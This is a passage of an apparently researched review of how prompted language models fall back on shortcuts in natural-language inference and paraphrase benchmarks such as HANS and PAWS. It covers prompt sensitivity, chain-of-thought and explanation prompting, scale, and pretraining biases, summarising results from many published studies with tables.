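Instruction-tuned models tend to do better with instruction phrasings they trained on. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write new instructions for existing tasks, then compared how models did with these and with instructions from their own tuning data. The tasks came from two general benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, not from HANS or PAWS.

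The new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points for the five main models, from the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families. Accuracy fell much more on some tasks. T0++ dropped from 66.1% to 54.7% on questions with two possible answers, the format closest to HANS. In a further test, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored higher on average with an instruction from its training that described the wrong task than with a correct instruction it had not trained on.

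The gap in Flan-T5's performance between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as the model grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Since all these models were instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show whether tuning made them more or less sensitive to the wording of instructions than their base models. The gap does mean that a template resembling a tuned model's training data can give that model an advantage over a base model or a model tuned on other data.

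Changing a prompt's layout can affect results even when every instruction stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a word like "Passage", and the numbering of options, and kept the examples and their order fixed. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten plausible layouts and measured the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

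The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, on one task for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A spread that large is not typical, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. These figures probably understate the full range because they cover only ten layouts per task. For GPT-3.5, a search through 320 layouts gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

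Models remained sensitive to layout even when they were larger, saw more examples or had been instruction-tuned. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A size comparison that uses a single layout can therefore give a clear result in the wrong direction.

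### How consistent are a model's answers?

Average accuracy can stay the same while a model changes many of its individual answers. Weber and colleagues measured this with 600 ANLI items and 1,536 combinations of settings, varying the model, the instruction, the number of examples, their labels and more. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement expected by chance:

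*Kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the answers never changed, and 0 means that they agreed no more than chance would predict. The highest value in *The ICL Consistency Test*, across all models and types of change, is 0.75. If a model uses the three ANLI labels equally often, a kappa of 0.75 means that about one in six of its answers changed.

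Weber and colleagues found that the instruction attached to the test item had by far the largest effect on answers, and its effect also varied most between settings. The number of examples, their labels and the instructions attached to them had small but reliable effects. By contrast, examples had large effects on MT-NLG and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weber and colleagues used two or five examples in every prompt, so they did not measure the effect of going from none to two, which is where MT-NLG gained most of its accuracy.

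In this study, the instruction-tuned Alpaca models were generally more consistent than the LLaMA base models, and they became more consistent with size. Across all the types of change, the base models did not become more consistent with size. Alpaca differs from LLaMA only in its instruction tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of tuning fairly well.

These four studies of wording and layout date from 2021 to 2023, so we can't use their figures to judge how sensitive the models of 2026 are. Later results on inference and paraphrase suggest that newer models were still sensitive to the prompt in 2024 and 2025. Changing one phrase in the question greatly changed how often Llama 3 8B called PAWS-Wiki pairs paraphrases. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning raised GPT-4o's score on HANS but lowered it on MNLI.

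### What a fair report should contain

To report a prompted model's score fairly, researchers should use several prompts, chosen before anyone looks at the test results. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of accuracy over plausible prompt layouts instead of a single figure. Researchers should do the same for the wording of the instruction and the answer words. Those who want to report their best prompt should choose it on separate labelled pairs and say how many prompts they tried.

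A comparison of model sizes should also use several random sets of examples. With the best of Mosbach and colleagues' ten sets of MNLI examples, the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored about 16 points above its average on HANS, so one lucky draw could have changed their conclusion. Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023) provide a usable standard in *InstructEval*, where they measure the standard deviation of accuracy over 16 random sets of examples and, separately, over 16 random orders. With 16 draws, the standard error of the average is a quarter of that standard deviation.

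Reports of few-shot results should also state the number of examples, their labels, the dataset they came from and, for HANS, whether any shared a template with the test item. They should say whether the prompt included an instruction. Ajith and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that task instructions helped when the prompt had no examples but usually lowered accuracy slightly when it had some.

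Most of the changes in this section would be impossible to interpret without scores for each label. For HANS, that means separate accuracy figures for entailed and non-entailed items in each of the three parts. If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can also report, for example, how often a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

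This doesn't have to take much compute. Testing ten prompts with 16 draws of examples each, on 600 HANS items per combination, takes 96,000 queries, or about three passes through the full set.

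## Does reasoning before answering help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, has mixed effects on HANS. Yuan and colleagues found that it notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but Mueller and colleagues found that it made most of their models rely on them more. Much of the improvement in the first study disappears when accuracy on entailed items is also counted. The losses in the second study are larger, and probably come from the kind of reasoning its prompts demonstrated.

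### Reasoning in the model's own words

In Shortcut Suite, the zero-shot reasoning prompt told the model to think step by step, write an analysis and then choose one of the three labels. The table compares this prompt with the ordinary zero-shot prompt. Each figure is a percentage, averaged from Yuan and colleagues' scores on the three parts of HANS.

| Model | Non-entailed, direct | Non-entailed, reasoning | Balanced, direct | Balanced, reasoning |
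| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.8 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 64.5 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.0 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 74.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 27.3 | 28.3 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 37.3 | 40.7 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 16.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 43.1 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA-3-Instruct 8B | 59.2 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 69.4 |
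| LLaMA-3-Instruct 70B | 49.3 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 75.1 |

Across the ten models, reasoning raised accuracy on non-entailed items by 9 points on average and lowered it on entailed items by 7. Balanced accuracy therefore rose by only about one point. Reasoning mainly made models answer "entailment" less often.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat shows how misleading non-entailment accuracy can be. On the constituent part, its accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, one of the improvements that Yuan and colleagues highlight. But its accuracy on entailed items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the model went from accepting nearly everything to answering almost at random. Its balanced accuracy slipped from 48.4% to 47.8%.

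GPT-4 did improve on the same part, rejecting 94% of the false conclusions with reasoning and 80% without, while its accuracy on true conclusions stayed at about 96%. However, three MNLI examples without reasoning raised the rejection rate to 92%, so reasoning was not the only way to improve it. On the subsequence part, reasoning lowered GPT-4's non-entailment accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3%. The reasoning scores appear to come from 150 items per label, so this drop is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

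LLaMA-3-Instruct 70B also improved on the constituent part, where its balanced accuracy rose from 47.5%, which is below chance, to 60.1%, but it then rejected about half of the true conclusions. With reasoning, the 70B model beat the 8B model on HANS as a whole but still trailed it by seven points on the constituent part. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models need suitable prompting to make full use of their abilities. The averages support this, but reasoning did not remove inverse scaling on the constituent part.

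Yuan and colleagues also prompted the eight models other than LLaMA-3 with three MNLI examples that included analyses written by GPT-4. Balanced accuracy rose for three models and fell for five, compared with the same kind of prompt without analyses. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B gained 13 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 10, while Gemini-Pro lost 8 and Mistral-7B lost 6.

The effect of reasoning first seems to depend on a model's initial score. The four models that had scored below 25% on non-entailed items all improved on them, and the four that had scored above 50% all got worse. Any change that disrupts a model's usual pattern of answers would produce some of this effect, since a model that always answers "entailment" can only improve on these items.

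Reasoning helped GPT-4 more on the MNLI pairs with an irrelevant negation. In the few-shot test, the share of above-chance performance that it kept on these pairs rose from 32% to 68%. The two LLaMA-3 models, tested only without examples, kept about the same share with reasoning as without it.

### When the written reasoning restates the shortcut

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how a model can reason step by step and still follow the shortcut. The premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The professor recommended the bankers". The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, because the manager did the recommending and "near the professor" only describes where the manager was.

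Gemini-Pro's analysis has four steps. The first repeats the premise, and the second is that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". The third is that the two sentences are "syntactically identical" and so have the same meaning, and the fourth is that the premise entails the hypothesis. None of the steps addresses who recommended the bankers. The analysis presents the subsequence rule as an argument, supported by a false claim about grammar.

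In another example, the model does analyse the sentence but misreads it. The premise is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", which means that the doctors introduced the bankers. The model rewrites this as some doctors believing *that* the managers introduced the bankers. It then reasons that the managers may have done so, and concludes that the hypothesis is true. Even if its reading of the premise were right, the doctors' belief could be false, so the premise would not entail the hypothesis.

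Yuan and colleagues tried to measure such faults automatically by using a separate NLI model to look for contradictions between the steps of an analysis. For most models, more than half of the analyses failed this check. But the measure is unreliable on HANS. GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical-overlap item right with the zero-shot reasoning prompt, yet only 11% of its analyses passed. A correct analysis of "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" has to mention both claims, which the checker may treat as a contradiction.

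### Worked grammatical explanations

Mueller and colleagues added a short hand-written description of the grammar to each of the eight MNLI examples in their prompt, to show the models what kind of reasoning to write. For a pair about regulations that reduce emissions, they wrote that in both sentences "regulations" is the agent, "emissions" is an object inside a clause, and "reduce" is inside a clause. They then gave the answer, "Yes".

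The table shows accuracy on their 600 HANS items before and after they added these explanations, in per cent.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-001 | 58 → 99 | 82 → 2 | 70.0 → 50.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97 | 81 → 59 | 86.5 → 78.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 | 81.2 → 77.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100 | 70 → 48 | 83.7 → 73.8 |
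| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 → 8 | 39 → 9 | 60.7 → 8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 | 80.5 → 77.5 |
| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 60 → 55 | 79.0 → 77.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 39 → 46 | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 | 80.8 → 74.3 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 | 78.8 → 73.3 |

Balanced accuracy fell for nine of the ten models. The changes for GPT-4, PaLM, Flan-PaLM and text-davinci-002 are small enough to be due to chance, but the other six models clearly got worse. CodeLlama is an exception only on non-entailed items, where it rejected more false conclusions. Its rejections of true conclusions rose even more, so it became worse at telling the two apart.

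GPT-3.5-Turbo's balanced accuracy of 8.8% most likely means that its responses often contained no answer the scoring could recognise, because guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results on the separate parts of HANS suggest that the content of the reasoning is the main difference. The next table gives the average change in balanced accuracy in points. For Mueller and colleagues, it leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored below 10% on both labels after the change, and text-davinci-001, which answered "yes" to almost everything.

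| HANS part | Own reasoning, zero-shot (Yuan and colleagues, ten models) | Grammatical explanations (Mueller and colleagues, eight models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Subsequence | −0.9 | −5.3 |
| Constituent | +3.9 | −9.9 |

Grammatical explanations did the most harm on the constituent part, where reasoning in the model's own words helped most. This is likely because listing matching parts doesn't help when the hypothesis is a clause copied from the premise. For example, the artist is the subject of "slept" in both the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept", so a list of matching parts suggests "yes". The right answer depends on what "if" means, which a model can consider when reasoning freely, but the sample explanation has no step for it.

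Lexical-overlap items suit this kind of explanation better, because they depend on who did what to whom. On these items, code-davinci-002's balanced accuracy rose from 90% to 96.5%. The explanations can still be wrong, as in an example from Mueller and colleagues where the premise is "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer advised the actor". The model's explanation wrongly names the actor as the subject of the second sentence and assigns the two verbs to the wrong sentences. The model then answers "Yes", even though its explanation gives the sentences different subjects.

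The use of MNLI examples explains less of the difference in results than the choice of models does. Yuan and colleagues' few-shot reasoning prompt also contained worked MNLI examples, yet it raised balanced accuracy on the constituent part by about two points on average. Most of Mueller and colleagues' models started with balanced accuracies of about 80% or more, while many of the models in Shortcut Suite started near 50%, so their scores had little room to fall.

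Both teams tested GPT-4, though perhaps not the same version, and their results for it barely conflict. Reasoning changed its average balanced accuracy by less than one point in each of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons and lowered it by three points in Mueller and colleagues' study. Neither team ran both kinds of reasoning prompt on the same models, which would settle how much the content of the reasoning matters.

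Giving a model a ready-made analysis has similar risks. When Min and colleagues added meaning graphs to GPT-4o's prompt, the similarity of the two graphs influenced the model's answers more than the correct labels justified. Apparently, a model can judge a pair of sentences by how much their analyses overlap, much as it can by how much the sentences themselves overlap.

### Adding explanations to the examples

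Another approach is to add explanations in ordinary language to the solved examples, so that the model writes a similar explanation before its own answer. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with eight examples, from SNLI for inference and from QQP for paraphrase. They compared explanations written by people with ones written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo), which was first given one human explanation for each label. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

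| Model | HANS: none | HANS: human | HANS: ChatGPT | PAWS-QQP: none | PAWS-QQP: human | PAWS-QQP: ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 69.7 | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |

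Prompting with ChatGPT's explanations raised HANS accuracy for all five models, by about five points on average, but human explanations lowered it for four. He et al. found that models prompted with human explanations often just repeated the premise and hypothesis in an "if... then" sentence. For example, given "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not.

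The explanations also had to match their examples to help. When He and colleagues swapped explanations between examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no explanations. This control shows that the benefit didn't come merely from a longer prompt or from writing more text before the answer.

The PAWS-QQP results are much weaker. Always answering "not paraphrase" scores 71.8% on the development pairs, and only Mistral with ChatGPT's explanations scored higher, by less than one point. Llama 2 70B, ten times larger than Mistral, scored more than 20 points lower, though Mistral may have answered "not paraphrase" more often.

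Newer models gained less from a single explanation. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) repeated the approach and added a version in which the model writes an argument for every possible label before choosing one. The study again used eight examples from SNLI or QQP, and averaged results over four random draws of examples and test items.

| Model | HANS: label only | HANS: one explanation | HANS: every label | PAWS: label only | PAWS: one explanation | PAWS: every label |
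| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

On HANS, explaining every label raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall accuracy by 12 points but made almost no difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which already scored above 86%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better balance between the two labels.

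On PAWS, one explanation slightly lowered the average score of every model. Explaining every label raised the average for four of the five models, but part of that gain may come from answering "not paraphrase" more often. Phi-4 gained 6 points on PAWS but lost 10 on QQP, which would be expected if it had become too strict about what counts as a paraphrase. GPT-4o gained 6 points on PAWS and lost 5 on QQP. Gemini 2.0 Flash is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because it gained 8 points on PAWS while its QQP score stayed about the same.

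Honda and Oka also simply told GPT-4o to think step by step, though only on ANLI, which raised accuracy by about four points, roughly as much as adding one explanation to each example. When they asked the model to consider every label without giving it worked examples, it often wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead and did no better.

### Training models to explain their answers

Fine-tuning a model to explain its answers doesn't reliably fix its failures on HANS either. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, trained models on SNLI and ANLI to give a label followed by an explanation. This method changes the model's weights, despite the word "Prompting" in the title. Because the model gives the label before the explanation, any benefit must come from the training.

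The method worked well on several challenge sets, raising the accuracy of T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, from 57.9% to 74.8% on the third round of ANLI. Kavumba and colleagues also trained a larger model, T0, with the premises removed, so that it could only do the task by using shortcuts. T0 scored 63.7% when trained on labels alone, but 33.1%, no better than guessing, when it also had to explain its answers.

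On HANS, however, T5-3B's score fell from 46.3% to 30.3% on the subsequence part and from 38.6% to 17.1% on the constituent part. (These appear to be non-entailment accuracies, since the smallest model scored between 0% and 3% on every part.) BART-large, with only 400 million parameters, improved on the same parts, from 27.3% to 63.7% and from 22.4% to 63.8%. Kavumba and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on explanations can evidently stop a model from relying on telltale words in the hypothesis, yet the model may still predict entailment when the hypothesis is a clause copied from the premise.

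Poor explanations can make predictions worse, as Zhou and Tan (2021) found in an earlier experiment, *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They wrote an explanation for each HANS template, such as "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist". One BERT-based model learned to generate these explanations, and a second BERT model predicted the label from the sentence pair and the generated text. With up to 16 training items per template, this method always did worse than training BERT on the labels alone, even on familiar templates and words.

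The generated explanations often looked right but were factually wrong. When the test sentences used unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the sentences. Training first on SNLI explanations reduced this to about 60%. Correct explanations raised accuracy a lot, but they also revealed some answers, because the phrase "we do not know" appeared only with non-entailed pairs.

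### Models trained to reason at length

Honda and Oka's comparison includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The distilled model scored 74.7% on HANS with label-only examples, similar to GPT-3's score in Si and colleagues' test, and explaining every label raised its score to 81.7%. It did poorly on ordinary inference, scoring 60% to 66% on SNLI, and had the lowest PAWS score of the five models under every prompt. Honda and Oka did not test the same Llama model without the reasoning training, so their results don't isolate the effect of that training.

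No HANS or PAWS results turned up for OpenAI's o-series or GPT-5 and later models, the full-size DeepSeek-R1, Claude, or Qwen's reasoning models, so it is still unknown how well current reasoning models do on these tests.

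## Why does scale not reliably remove shortcuts?

A larger model usually reads sentences more accurately, but it can still rely on a shortcut enough to get the answer wrong. Pretraining itself also teaches models shortcuts, some of them strong. There is weaker evidence that larger models pick up accidental patterns in a prompt more readily, but this tendency can't explain failures on HANS when the prompt contains no examples. A model may also read the sentences correctly but lean towards one answer. Most of the relevant experiments used tasks other than HANS and PAWS, so they give better evidence of which explanations are possible than of which one accounts for a particular score.

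### Better reading can still lose to a shortcut

*Peel, Don't Whack* analyses a simple classifier that bases its answer on several features of an item. One is the true feature, such as what the sentences mean, and the rest are shortcuts. Each feature votes for a label, and the classifier learns to weight each vote by its log-odds of being right:

*Weight* = ln(share of training items it gets right ÷ share it gets wrong)

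To label a new item, the classifier adds up the weights for each label and picks the label with the larger total. If every shortcut points to the wrong label, the classifier is correct only if the true feature's weight exceeds the sum of the shortcuts' weights. The rule assumes that the two labels are equally common and that, for a given label, the features' errors are independent.

Here is an example with one shortcut and two possible levels of reading ability:

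| Feature | Right in training | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading of the sentences, weaker reader | 90% | 2.20 |
| Shortcut | 95% | 2.94 |
| Reading of the sentences, stronger reader | 98% | 3.89 |

When the shortcut and a model's reading of the text give different answers, the weaker reader follows the shortcut and the stronger reader doesn't. Following the shortcut makes sense for the weaker reader because the shortcut is right in 68% of these cases in its training data. The same choice fails on the challenge set items designed to break the shortcut, because the shortcut is always wrong on them.

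According to this rule, better reading may have no effect on a challenge set until accuracy crosses a threshold. In the example, improving from 90% to 94% would change nothing, but improving from 94% to 96% would correct the model's answer on every item it had already read correctly. Weak shortcuts can also combine to outweigh good reading. Reading that is right 98% of the time outweighs a single shortcut that is right 95% of the time. If a second shortcut that is right only 75% of the time points the same way, the two together outweigh the reading by 4.04 to 3.89 in log-odds.

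Removing a shortcut can cause new errors. Suppose that the 90% reader and a shortcut that is right 80% of the time both favour the correct label, while the 95% shortcut favours the wrong one. The model answers correctly because the first two have a combined weight of 3.58, against 2.94 for the 95% shortcut. If the model stops using the 80% shortcut, it gets these items wrong. Accuracy on the worst group of items never falls when a shortcut is removed, but accuracy on other groups can. A larger model could therefore rely on fewer shortcuts and still do worse on some types of sentence.

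The MNLI counts from McCoy and colleagues give a rough estimate of where the thresholds for HANS might lie. If the three counts are nested, as the heuristics are, we can subtract the narrower categories from the broader ones. "Entailment" is then right for 82% of the pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, and for about 95% of those in which it copies an unbroken run of words or a whole clause. By the additive rule, a model trained on MNLI would need to read more than 82% of pairs correctly to overcome the shortcut on the lexical overlap part of HANS, and more than about 95% on the other two parts. This fits with fine-tuned models doing best on lexical overlap. Prompted models show a similar pattern, but their thresholds would depend on other training data, which the MNLI counts don't cover.

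Reading every training pair correctly may not be enough to remove shortcuts either. If the true feature and the shortcuts are always right in training, relying on any of them gives the same accuracy. In this model, ordinary training then weights each feature by the square of its signal strength, so two shortcuts with a strength of 0.8 each outweigh a true feature with a strength of 1, by 1.28 to 1. Word overlap is easy to detect, so it might keep its influence on language models in a similar way.

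In simulations, the rule disagreed with fitted classifiers on only 0.39% of 7,680 checks, and the changes it predicted also appeared in neural networks trained to classify images. But it only illustrates how trained classifiers can behave and is not a finding about prompted language models. A prompted model hasn't necessarily trained on labelled examples of the task, and the errors of different language features are rarely independent.

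### Pretraining teaches shortcuts of its own

A zero-shot prompt avoids the quirks of a labelled dataset, but not those of ordinary text. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and PaLM-540B for shortcuts based on such quirks. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so a shortcut that all three use probably comes from pretraining.

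Their main dataset was Levy/Holt, in which the premise and hypothesis name the same two things but connect them with different verb phrases. They chose pairs where entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the reverse is not true. Each prompt included four solved examples with explanations.

One shortcut is to accept a hypothesis because it states a familiar fact. To identify such facts, McKenna and colleagues showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then paired each hypothesis with a premise containing a random verb phrase. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", although the hypothesis may sound familiar. In a manual check, about 87% of the new pairs were clearly not entailed and about 10%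 were entailed by accident.

LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" to these pairs when it considered the hypothesis true, compared with 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM. GPT-3.5 accepted 41% of the hypotheses it considered true and 19% of the others. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only to 39% and 18%.

Names seem to help models recall these facts. Replacing the names in a pair with others of the same type should not change whether one sentence entails the other. But GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailed pairs with the original names, 66.5% with rare replacements and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about something, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it.

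Another shortcut is to accept a hypothesis if its verb phrase is more common in ordinary text than the premise's. To keep familiar facts from affecting the test, the researchers replaced names with placeholders such as "location X". LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a random premise-hypothesis pair when the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the familiar-fact test on newer models, without examples in the prompt. Both teams split the pairs by whether the familiar-fact shortcut gives the right answer. Their scores measure how well a model ranks entailed pairs above the others, with 0 at chance level and 100 perfect.

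| Model | Examples in prompt | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Names masked: shortcut right | Names masked: shortcut wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 4 | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 4 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 4 | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0 | 81.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 2.4 |

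Llama 3 may have used the premise even though it scored near zero on the "shortcut wrong" group. That group contains only non-entailed hypotheses that the model already treats as true and entailed ones that it doesn't, so even a moderate bias towards familiar statements can ruin the ranking. Llama 3 scored 36.7 on all the pairs together, so it had some ability to judge entailment.

Familiar facts may not explain the whole gap. Masking the names, which leaves the model no particular fact to recall, reduced the gap considerably for the three models in the original study, but only from 81 to 68 points for Llama 3. Some verb phrases may make a statement sound plausible whatever names go with it.

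More training text won't necessarily weaken these shortcuts, because they reflect real regularities in language. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) points out that general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", which is more common. Across such verb pairs in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, the general verb is on average about three times as frequent as the specific one. A model that learns to predict entailment when the hypothesis has the more common verb will therefore often be right.

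Cheng and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3 Instruct on Levy/Holt pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that break it. They also fine-tuned both models on a separate inference dataset. Higher scores again mean better ranking.

| Model | Fits the pattern | Breaks it | Gap | Fine-tuned: fits | Fine-tuned: breaks | Fine-tuned: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
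| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the 70B model scored about ten points higher than the 8B model on pairs where the shortcut works and about nine points higher on pairs where it doesn't, so the gap between the two kinds of pair did not shrink. This is the best evidence here that a larger model can be better at inference without relying less on a shortcut. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score by 11 points on pairs where the shortcut works and by less than one point on the others.

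Familiarity or plausibility also affects the logical judgements of some more recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Most did better when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion.

These shortcuts can't easily explain failures on HANS, though. Its sentences are about unnamed lawyers and doctors, so they state no familiar facts, and the hypothesis usually repeats a verb from the premise, so neither sentence has the more common verb. A pretraining shortcut that explained these failures would be something like treating any clause in a sentence as true. Training on ordinary writing may encourage this, but none of these studies measured it.

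### Do larger models pick up patterns in the prompt more readily?

Solved examples can contain accidental patterns, and a model that is better at learning from examples may also be better at learning these patterns. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by planting shortcuts in prompts. In a sentiment task with four examples, they added a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then added the same text to test items with the other label. A model that associated the text with the first label would get these items wrong.

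Tang and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts, but their detailed scores for OPT, which they tested at four sizes, only partly support this. The classification columns average scores over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset. The last column averages scores for two kinds of planted marker on two tasks that involve extracting a name or date.

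| OPT size | Accuracy without shortcut (%) | Drop with planted word (points) | Drop with planted sentence (points) | Drop on extraction tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

With a planted word, the 13-billion-parameter model lost about twice as much accuracy as any smaller one. With a planted sentence, size made little difference, and on extraction the two larger models lost less than the two smaller ones. The large version of GPT-2 lost far more accuracy than the base version, but the base version scored close to 50% on the sentiment tasks to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

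The experiment shows that models can pick up planted shortcuts from a prompt. Adding the same text to the examples but not to the test items changed accuracy by less than about seven points in every case, so damage to the examples can't explain the larger drops. In a test with eight examples, planting the shortcut in just one caused a large drop. The researchers left out inference because prompted models were poor at it, so the results don't show how planted shortcuts would affect accuracy on HANS.

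In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect of size by reversing the labels in the examples. In a sentiment prompt, for instance, every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They used 16 examples per label, on tasks that included QQP and RTE. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score well below 50%.

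Smaller models barely changed their answers when the labels were reversed. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three sizes had the same training data, and its accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore count it as a "small" model, which makes the conclusion about size partly circular.

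Instruction tuning had a different effect from size. Flan-PaLM never scored clearly below chance with reversed labels, so it relied more on their ordinary meanings than PaLM did. It was also better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the 8-billion-parameter version gained almost ten points. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens learning from examples, but strengthens the use of prior knowledge more.

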